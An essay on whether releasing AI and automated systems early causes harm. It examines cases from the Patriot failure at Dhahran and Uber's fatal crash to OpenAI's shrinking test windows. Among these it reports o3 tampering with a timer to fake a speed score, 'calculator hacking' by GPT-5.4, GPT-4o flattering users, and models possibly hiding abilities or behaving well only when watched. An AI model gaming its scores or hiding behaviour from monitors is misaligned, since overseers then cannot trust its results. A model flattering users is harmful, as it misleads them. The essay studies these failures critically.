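Early promises were only one cause of the lost funding. A law to reduce the federal deficit also led to cuts in Strategic Computing, and the cuts to programmes like it were larger because President Reagan protected missile defence. Overpromising also had benefits. The 1954 demonstration helped establish machine translation as a field worth funding, and the money Cooper raised also paid for speech recognition research that met or exceeded its goals.

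The choice of cases probably makes early AI look worse than it was. Historians and journalists are more likely to remember a robot vehicle that DARPA showed to reporters than a planning system in a naval headquarters. Strategic Computing is a partial check on this bias, because its plan named three products before anyone knew how they would turn out. The Navy's went into use, the Air Force's produced some useful components, and the Army's ended early. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's projects fail because the agency deliberately takes on risky ones, so cancellation alone doesn't show that a project was rushed.

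Successes can be exaggerated too, since companies like to publicise their savings and have little reason to publicise an expert system they stopped using. But injuries tend to make a failure famous, so if these systems had hurt many people, a selection of well-known cases would probably include some of those failures.

But few of these systems could have hurt anyone. The translation program and the perceptron were demonstrated to reporters, the robot vehicle drove around a test site, and people could check the results from XCON and DART. Their record is therefore little guide to software that acts in combat without such a check, like that of the Patriot battery at Dhahran in the Gulf War, the war that also made DART's reputation.

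## What investigations found in automated systems fielded early

Official investigators can obtain logs, internal messages and interviews that outsiders seldom see. After deaths or large losses, they examined a missile battery, a self-driving test car, a hospital's AI project and an airliner. They usually established what had failed, but whether they also found out why people had hurried depended on the scope of the investigation.

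### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

An Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran on 25 February 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, and the Americans fired no Patriot missiles at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe. It expected targets flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and crews that moved every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in one place and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 mph. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the system's computer handled time:

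1. When the radar found an object that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next, using its speed and the time of the last detection. The system then looked for the missile only in a small area around that point, called the range gate.
2. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds.
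3. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer, a 1970s design, could store only 24 binary digits, so each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short.
4. The error grew with every tick. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the calculated time was 0.34 seconds behind.

| Hours since restart | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
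|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 metres |

Army officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the range gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but even at 3,750 mph (about 1,680 metres per second), the shift would have been about 575 metres.

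The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, the Army could have calculated from this figure that the system would fail after about 20 hours. It didn't do so because officials assumed other crews never ran their batteries for so long.

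They wrote a correction, which was ready on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Unlike the cheap patches in the sell-first models, this one had to travel by air and road to a war zone. Crews also had to shut a battery down for at least an hour or two to install new software.

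The Army was using Patriots for a job they had not been designed to do because of the war. But GAO mentions no cancelled test or rushed delivery date, and keeping the Patriots at home until they were ready would have left Dhahran without them. An instruction to restart the computer every few hours would also have prevented the tracking error without waiting for the new software, because a restart took only 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The battery might still have missed the Scud.

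A long endurance test would have exposed the fault, but the Army ran one only after the war. The programme's operational testing came late, but earlier testing would probably not have included such a test, because the Army had never expected crews to run a battery for days.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier to concentrate on development. The system was therefore still being tested, and Herzberg had not agreed to take part.

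The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
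| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It instead relied on assumptions about each kind of object, predicting that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Uber had also not programmed it to assume that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian,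 and it never classified Herzberg as one.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring very hard or very sudden braking. It then did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

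The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. But British researchers who recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy also found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

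### The human safety driver

Without these protections, Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

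The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to counter this. Uber banned phones and filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

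Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

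### Was Uber in a hurry?

Uber knew that people might cross away from crosswalks. It trained operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. More development time would probably have helped too. By September 2018, Uber had software that stored an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also worked with Volvo to make the two braking systems compatible, partly by changing the frequency of Uber's radars. It resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, at no more than 25 mph.

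The evidence that Uber went ahead because of pressure is weaker, since the NTSB listed neither a deadline nor competition as a cause or contributing factor. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

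NTSB's report comes closest to giving a motive when it describes Uber's explanation for removing the second person. Uber said that a new tablet had made the recording job simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars, which suggests that it wanted to test faster. In a separate statement, NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said instead that the tests had been going so well that Uber thought it could do without a dedicated observer, which would make overconfidence as much to blame as hurry.

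Press reports described more direct pressure. Within days of the crash, the *New York Times* reported that Uber aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that managers in Arizona wanted to give the chief executive a smooth ride during a visit planned for April. It also reported that some employees had warned managers about relying on a single operator. The newspaper cited internal documents and unnamed sources, and NTSB made no finding on the target or the visit. Even if the reports were accurate, competition did not force Uber to remove the second person. Its rival Cruise kept two people in each car, and Waymo, another rival, expanded its service gradually.

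### IBM Watson and cancer treatment

IBM used the name Watson for several AI products, including two for cancer care that people often confuse. IBM developed Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. The University of Texas audited the other system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which IBM was developing with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston.

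MD Anderson and IBM announced the Expert Advisor in October 2013, and the hospital shelved it in late 2016, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* (Becker's Hospital Review). The system was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials (*University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, ITPro, 2017). By the time it was audited, the project had cost more than $62 million.

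The auditors reviewed MD Anderson's purchase of the system. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the hospital skirted the university's purchasing rules. The project also bypassed the hospital's usual approval process for information technology, according to the audit as quoted in Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*. An article carried by the news aggregator MacSurfer adds that most of the agreements were not competitively bid. The consulting firm PwC was supposed to write a business plan for any cancer products from the project, so MD Anderson was thinking about sales as well as its own patients.

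These findings show that MD Anderson committed a great deal of money without the usual checks, but not that the software gave bad advice or that anyone rushed it into use. The hospital lost money on the system, but by shelving it after three years of development, it avoided relying on software that was not ready.

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the previous year that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology. IBM's own specialists and its customers had identified these errors while the company was promoting the product. The presentations attributed the errors partly to the system's training on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases. In one example, the system recommended that a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely receive a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial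 Sloan Kettering said it believed that this recommendation came from a test and involved no real patient.

If the presentations were accurate, people at IBM knew about serious faults while the company was still selling the product. STAT did not identify a patient harmed by the advice, but that is only weak evidence that the system was safe. Doctors made the final decisions, and a cancer specialist would probably notice an obviously dangerous recommendation. But a plausible one that was slightly worse than the best treatment would be harder to notice, and its effects would be hard to distinguish from the course of the disease.

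### Boeing's 737 MAX

The flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX was not AI, but the case is a useful comparison because investigators had extensive evidence about commercial pressure. The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, lists production pressure first among five themes. It concludes that efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule to compete with Airbus's A320neo sometimes jeopardised passengers' safety. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. In March 2017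 its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of such a requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Yet years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The day before the first crash, the same fault occurred on the same plane, which landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use.

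### How strong is the link from pressure to harm?

The 737 MAX has the strongest link between commercial pressure and early deployment. Boeing had evidence of the danger and a documented commercial reason to resist simulator training, and it later changed both the software and its advice on training. Even so, the committee's main statement on the causes of the crashes lists design flaws, wrong assumptions about pilots and management failures, without naming production pressure. Staff from one political party wrote the report, although they quoted Boeing's own messages at length. Those messages are better evidence of pressure over training than of pressure behind the decision to rely on one sensor.

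Uber comes second. The company knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks, and it removed a safeguard, the second person in each car, partly so that it could run more cars. That person might well have noticed Herzberg or told the operator to put her phone away. Uber fixed the main faults within months of stopping its tests. No official evidence shows that a deadline or a rival prompted these decisions, and careless management would explain most of them equally well.

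Dhahran ranks third, although its technical cause is the clearest. The war put the Patriot in a role it was not designed for and slowed delivery of the correction. But the decisive mistake was that officials did not work out how long the system could run safely, because they made a wrong assumption about how crews used their batteries. They may have been too busy to question that assumption, but GAO reports no evidence of this.

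No one has established that Watson for Oncology harmed a patient. But IBM had an obvious commercial reason to keep selling it, and internal presentations suggest that the company knew about the faults, so the case is good evidence that a company may sell a system it knows to be unreliable.

This order partly reflects the questions investigators asked. Congress asked GAO whether a software problem had caused the failure at Dhahran, and the Texas auditors were reviewing purchasing procedures. Neither GAO nor the auditors had much reason to find out who had set a deadline. The House committee spent 18 months investigating how Boeing designed the 737 MAX and got it approved, and obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the regulator, airlines and others. A similar search of Uber's or IBM's records might have moved either company up the list or cleared it.

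## What early release teaches that testing misses

The US Army never expected crews to run a Patriot battery for days, so it didn't test for that, and the clock fault was discovered only in war. Defenders of early release argue that nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a system, so some faults will appear only in use. They think it is better to find those faults while AI systems are still fairly weak.

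### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. It releases successive systems early so that the company and society can learn from their use. In 2023 OpenAI explained why in a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so it preferred to learn from a quick cycle of release and correction. It hoped that deploying less powerful versions first would reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right". It said a gradual transition would also give people and governments time to see what AI could do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were fairly low.

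By this reasoning, holding back releases gives the public less chance to adapt gradually. If a developer improves its model every three months but releases it only once in two years, people have to adjust to eight improvements at once, with no practice on the first seven.

The argument for learning from early release assumes gradual progress. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. If it did, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from weaker ones, and could prepare for it only by treating the weaker ones more cautiously than seemed necessary. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which helps developers make the next one safe.

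Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder, he argues that the gradual release of GPT-2, starting with smaller versions, was already iterative. If he is right, a developer can learn from how people use a system and still be very cautious.

The latest version of the claim, from OpenAI's chief executive, is more modest. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still wants society to deal with each level of capability in turn, but adds that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when developers will have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further. In 2023 the company also said it would change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, for instance because it sped up an unsafe race. Neither statement gives a measurement that would trigger such a change, so outsiders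 can't check whether one is due.

Releasing a model brings in revenue that pays for the next one, and it shows rivals what is possible. If frequent releases make progress faster overall, people get smaller steps but less time to adapt to them. Iterative deployment also suits a company that earns money from releases. The Decoder noted that another of Altman's principles justifies OpenAI's enormous spending on computing. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument for iterative deployment against what happened to systems in use, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

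### Tay and Bing chat

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Some users found they could make it repeat whatever they typed, and it was soon posting racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of misuse, but had overlooked this one. Microsoft learned that hostile strangers behave differently from cooperative testers, but it could probably have learned this in private by hiring a few dozen people to try to misuse the chatbot.

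The fault in Microsoft's Bing chatbot was harder to foresee. The company opened it to people from a waiting list in February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes became hostile or emotional, and it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. From the release, Microsoft learned about this fault and found that people chatted with its search tool for entertainment, which it had not fully expected. About ten days after the launch, it applied a crude remedy by limiting each conversation to five questions, and it later relaxed the limit.

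### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

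A hypothetical example shows how training can produce a flattering model without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour. Researchers there were working on problems related to flattery, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had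 helped cause the fault, so a flattering model was likely to pass.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported flattery. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for four or five days. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people acted on the faulty version's advice.

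OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor, so the case is poor evidence that pressure causes harm. It also doesn't show that release was the only way to find the fault. The company had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery. It began adding tests for flattery to its launch process after the rollback, and could have done so before. But it could have learned only from people's use of ChatGPT how many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen much less of a year earlier.

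### Learning from old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to learn some of the lessons of a release in advance. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the same grader checked real conversations.

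The method was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common when its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the kinds of fault that OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. But the researchers' forecasts of actual fault rates for GPT-5.4, released in 2026, were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would be the same as its predecessor's.

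Williams and colleagues' worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", a type of reward hacking, in which a model does what training rewards instead of what its developers want. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They think the main reason was that the simulation did not match real use closely enough.

GPT-5.4 also shows why testers miss rare faults. At the actual rate of calculator hacking, a million replies to users would contain about 350 cases, but 1,000 test replies would have had only about a 30% chance of containing even one. Williams and colleagues got their figure from the automated grader, however, not from complaints. Even with millions of users, the evidence may go unnoticed unless the developer looks for it.

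The method needs conversations from an earlier release, which supports part of OpenAI's doctrine, since having one system in use made the next easier to test. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of chats, although Williams and colleagues found that these gave weaker predictions. As such simulations improve, developers will have less reason to try an unfinished model on the public. Internal use can also substitute for public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credits iterative deployment with revealing behaviour that the company's tests had missed, but the model was only in limited internal use at the time. OpenAI then paused access and improved the safeguards.

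### Waymo's gradual expansion

Driverless cars offer much better data than chatbots, because someone usually notices a crash and researchers can count the miles. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its driverless taxis began carrying the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, gives these dates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of its study.

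By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but IIHS also found that its cars were safer than human drivers. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Counting only crashes of that kind, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was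 4% higher than for humans.

Establishing crash rates takes a great deal of driving. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that would normally be reported to the police. With so few, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per million miles. Serious crashes are rarer. Human drivers have 0.21 per million miles, so Waymo would have needed about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better. Closed-track tests could hardly supply this evidence, so some of the proof of safety for rare injuries has to come from use.

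But Waymo's record supports gradual release more than early release. The company had worked on the technology for 11 years before it offered the public driverless rides, and its overall crash rates don't show how much it learned from the service and how much it already knew. Like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, pedestrians in these cities had not volunteered for the experiment. They benefited on average, since Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, but nobody could have promised them that in 2020.

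### Why incident counts cannot give a rate of harm

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate how often their cars crash. Records of harm from AI in general also count incidents without measuring how much the systems are used. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, a Newsweek opinion article (Wray, 2026), reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

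This is a rise of 55%, but nobody knows how many times people used AI in either year. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if use doubled, but rose by about 30% if use grew by only 20%. The count also depends on how many incidents people notice and document, which may increase simply because AI is in the news. A total can mix trivial events with deaths, as the raw crash reports did before IIHS sorted them. The count doesn't show which systems went on sale before they were ready, so it can neither support nor refute the claim that early release causes harm.

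### When a release can teach safely

The harm a fault does before the developer removes it depends on how many people use the system, how often the fault harms them, and how long the developer takes to respond. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each day, and the developer needs four days to notice it and withdraw the system. The fault would harm 4,000 people in a release to 100 million, compared with 40 in a trial with one million. The developer might take longer to notice the fault in the trial, because there would be only ten cases a day instead of 1,000, but even if withdrawal took 16 days, the fault would harm 160 people.

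This calculation works only under certain conditions. People have to be able to see the fault, or the days of harm keep adding up. The developer has to be able to trace it to the system to know what to fix. The developer also has to be able to withdraw the system, and people have to be able to recover from what it did. The harm has to be small when someone first sees it, because a single serious case could outweigh everything the developer learns.

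| Fault | Visible | Traceable | Reversible | Small when first seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's abusive posts | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | To some users | Yes, to the update | The model, but not every decision people made | Probably, for most users |
| A driverless car's crash | Yes | Usually, from sensor records | The software, but not a death | For society, but not for the victim |
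| Help with a biological weapon | Probably not until an attack | Perhaps never | No | No |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Often not | Often not | No | Depends on the use |

Most everyday faults in chatbots meet the conditions reasonably well. Flattery is a partial exception, because the people it influences most may be the least likely to complain. Emotional dependence meets them even less well, because it may develop over months, and a doctor who sees one lonely patient cannot tell whether the chatbot made the loneliness worse.

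Catastrophic misuse meets none of the conditions. Someone who uses a model to design a biological weapon will hide it, so the first visible sign may be an outbreak, and fixing the model afterwards would not undo the harm. Open-weight models fail the reversibility condition whatever the fault, because developers cannot recall the copies. Wray cites a warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that people can also remove these models' safeguards and run them where nobody is monitoring. A model that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring would fail the visibility condition, and a long period of good behaviour in use would then be false reassurance.

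### Can staged release restore the conditions?

Defenders of iterative deployment don't propose to give everyone a model that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI expects to test a future model in secure settings if its risks become unacceptable, and may then limit access to trusted users or constrained environments. It might also release only the tools or technologies that the model develops. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

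Restricting access helps with several of the conditions. Fewer people can do harm before anybody notices, and a developer can watch a hundred known organisations far more closely than a hundred million strangers. The developer can also trace a problem to a particular account and cut that account off.

A staged release helps less with revealing problems, because someone still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was a small staged release, and its results made the company more confident in a faulty model. Trusted users are also unlikely to reveal what malicious users would do, as Microsoft found when it released Tay on Twitter after trying it with test groups. A developer can hire attackers, but it is then relying on testing again. If one stolen account is enough to cause a catastrophe, limiting the number of users makes the first failure less likely but does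 not reduce the harm it would do.

Restricted access also defeats part of the purpose of early release, because most people get no practice with a system that only selected organisations can use. They then have to adjust to a larger change when it becomes public, which OpenAI adopted iterative deployment to avoid.

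## How AI companies have decided on release since 2022

Developers still mostly decide for themselves how soon to release a model and to whom. Company documents and interviews with staff, many of them anonymous, show that since 2022 developers have sometimes hurried and sometimes held back.

### ChatGPT and Google's response

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's leaders told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. They had planned to wait for GPT-4, a stronger model that the company was still testing. According to the *New York Times*, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The hurry probably added little risk, because software developers could already use similar models through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI held GPT-4 back until March 2023.

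Google had its own chatbot technology but had chosen not to release it. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told employees that Google had to be more cautious than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation, CNBC reported. That same month, according to the *New York Times*, Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and the company was soon planning faster safety and fairness reviews.

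Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tried Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing Bard, had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

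There is good evidence that competition changed Google's decision about releasing a chatbot. Google already knew that its chatbots made things up, and the main difference that winter was that a rival had released one. The documented damage was mostly wrong answers and embarrassment.

### Testing GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developers' conference. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google. According to the *Washington Post*, safety staff felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in one week to meet the date, and the company sent invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun.

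A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests confirmed to the *Post* that the schedule had been squeezed and said the company was rethinking its approach. The team member also said, however, that a week had been enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

The pressure is unusually well documented here, because several people described the deadline and one newspaper linked it to a named rival. There is less evidence that it caused harm. Nobody has shown that longer testing would have found a dangerous fault in the model launched that May, and the flattery that OpenAI had to remove a year later came from a later update that was tested separately.

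### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Its sources, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They had six months to review GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. One person testing o3 said that testing had been more thorough "when [the technology] was less important."

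The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Another complaint was that OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training could make a model better at, for example, designing biological weapons, but had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. A further complaint was that testers worked on "checkpoints", unfinished versions that the company later changed.

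OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the work and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

The system card that OpenAI published for o3 that month says that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, worked on earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model for 15 days. METR wrote that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time, with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model.

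Even so, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that the code seemed to finish almost instantly. A short testing period can therefore be enough to catch a fault that is fairly common and leaves traces. METR also warned that tests on a fully trained model can give only limited assurance, however long they last, because a model might hide what it can do.

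OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. A computer can run thousands of known tests overnight, and by 2025 testers had tools and experience that they lacked when GPT-4 was new, so they lost less than the drop from six months to a few days suggests. OpenAI had also shown o3 in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to apply for early access. But automation helps least with faults that nobody has thought to test for. If the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 were of this kind, a 15-day window would have ended long before anyone noticed them.

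| Release | Time for tests | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Testers, to the *Financial Times* |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks | Staff, to the *Washington Post* |
| o3, April 2025 | Under a week for some testers | Testers, to the *Financial Times* |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days for METR | OpenAI's system card |
| Various models, by July 2026 | Days instead of weeks for some testers | Outside testers, to Axios |

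These figures cover different tests and different testers, so they support a general decline but not a precise one.

### Access as well as time

By July 2026, outside testers were complaining about limited access to the models as well as the shrinking number of days for testing. Axios reported that they often had to share a single connection to the model, with a limit on how fast they could send requests, and quickly reached their usage caps.

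Together, these limits make a tester much less likely to see a rare fault. Suppose a connection allows 1,000 test runs a day and a model does something dangerous once in 5,000 runs on average. A tester with sole use of the connection for three weeks can make 21,000 runs and has a 98% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If four testers share the connection for five days, each can make 1,250 runs and has a 22% chance.

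Both haste and cost limit testing. Large tests use a lot of computing capacity, which the developer then can't sell. Good tests have also become expensive to write. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

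Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed the short testing windows and limited access to testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. He told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who complains publicly about a five-day window may get no access next time, which suggests that public complaints understate the problem.

One remedy is to do without a final evaluation window. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed in the autumn of 2026 to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and has begun working with some. Such evaluators could start well before launch, but the company still decides whether to let them in.

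### Promises that depend on rivals

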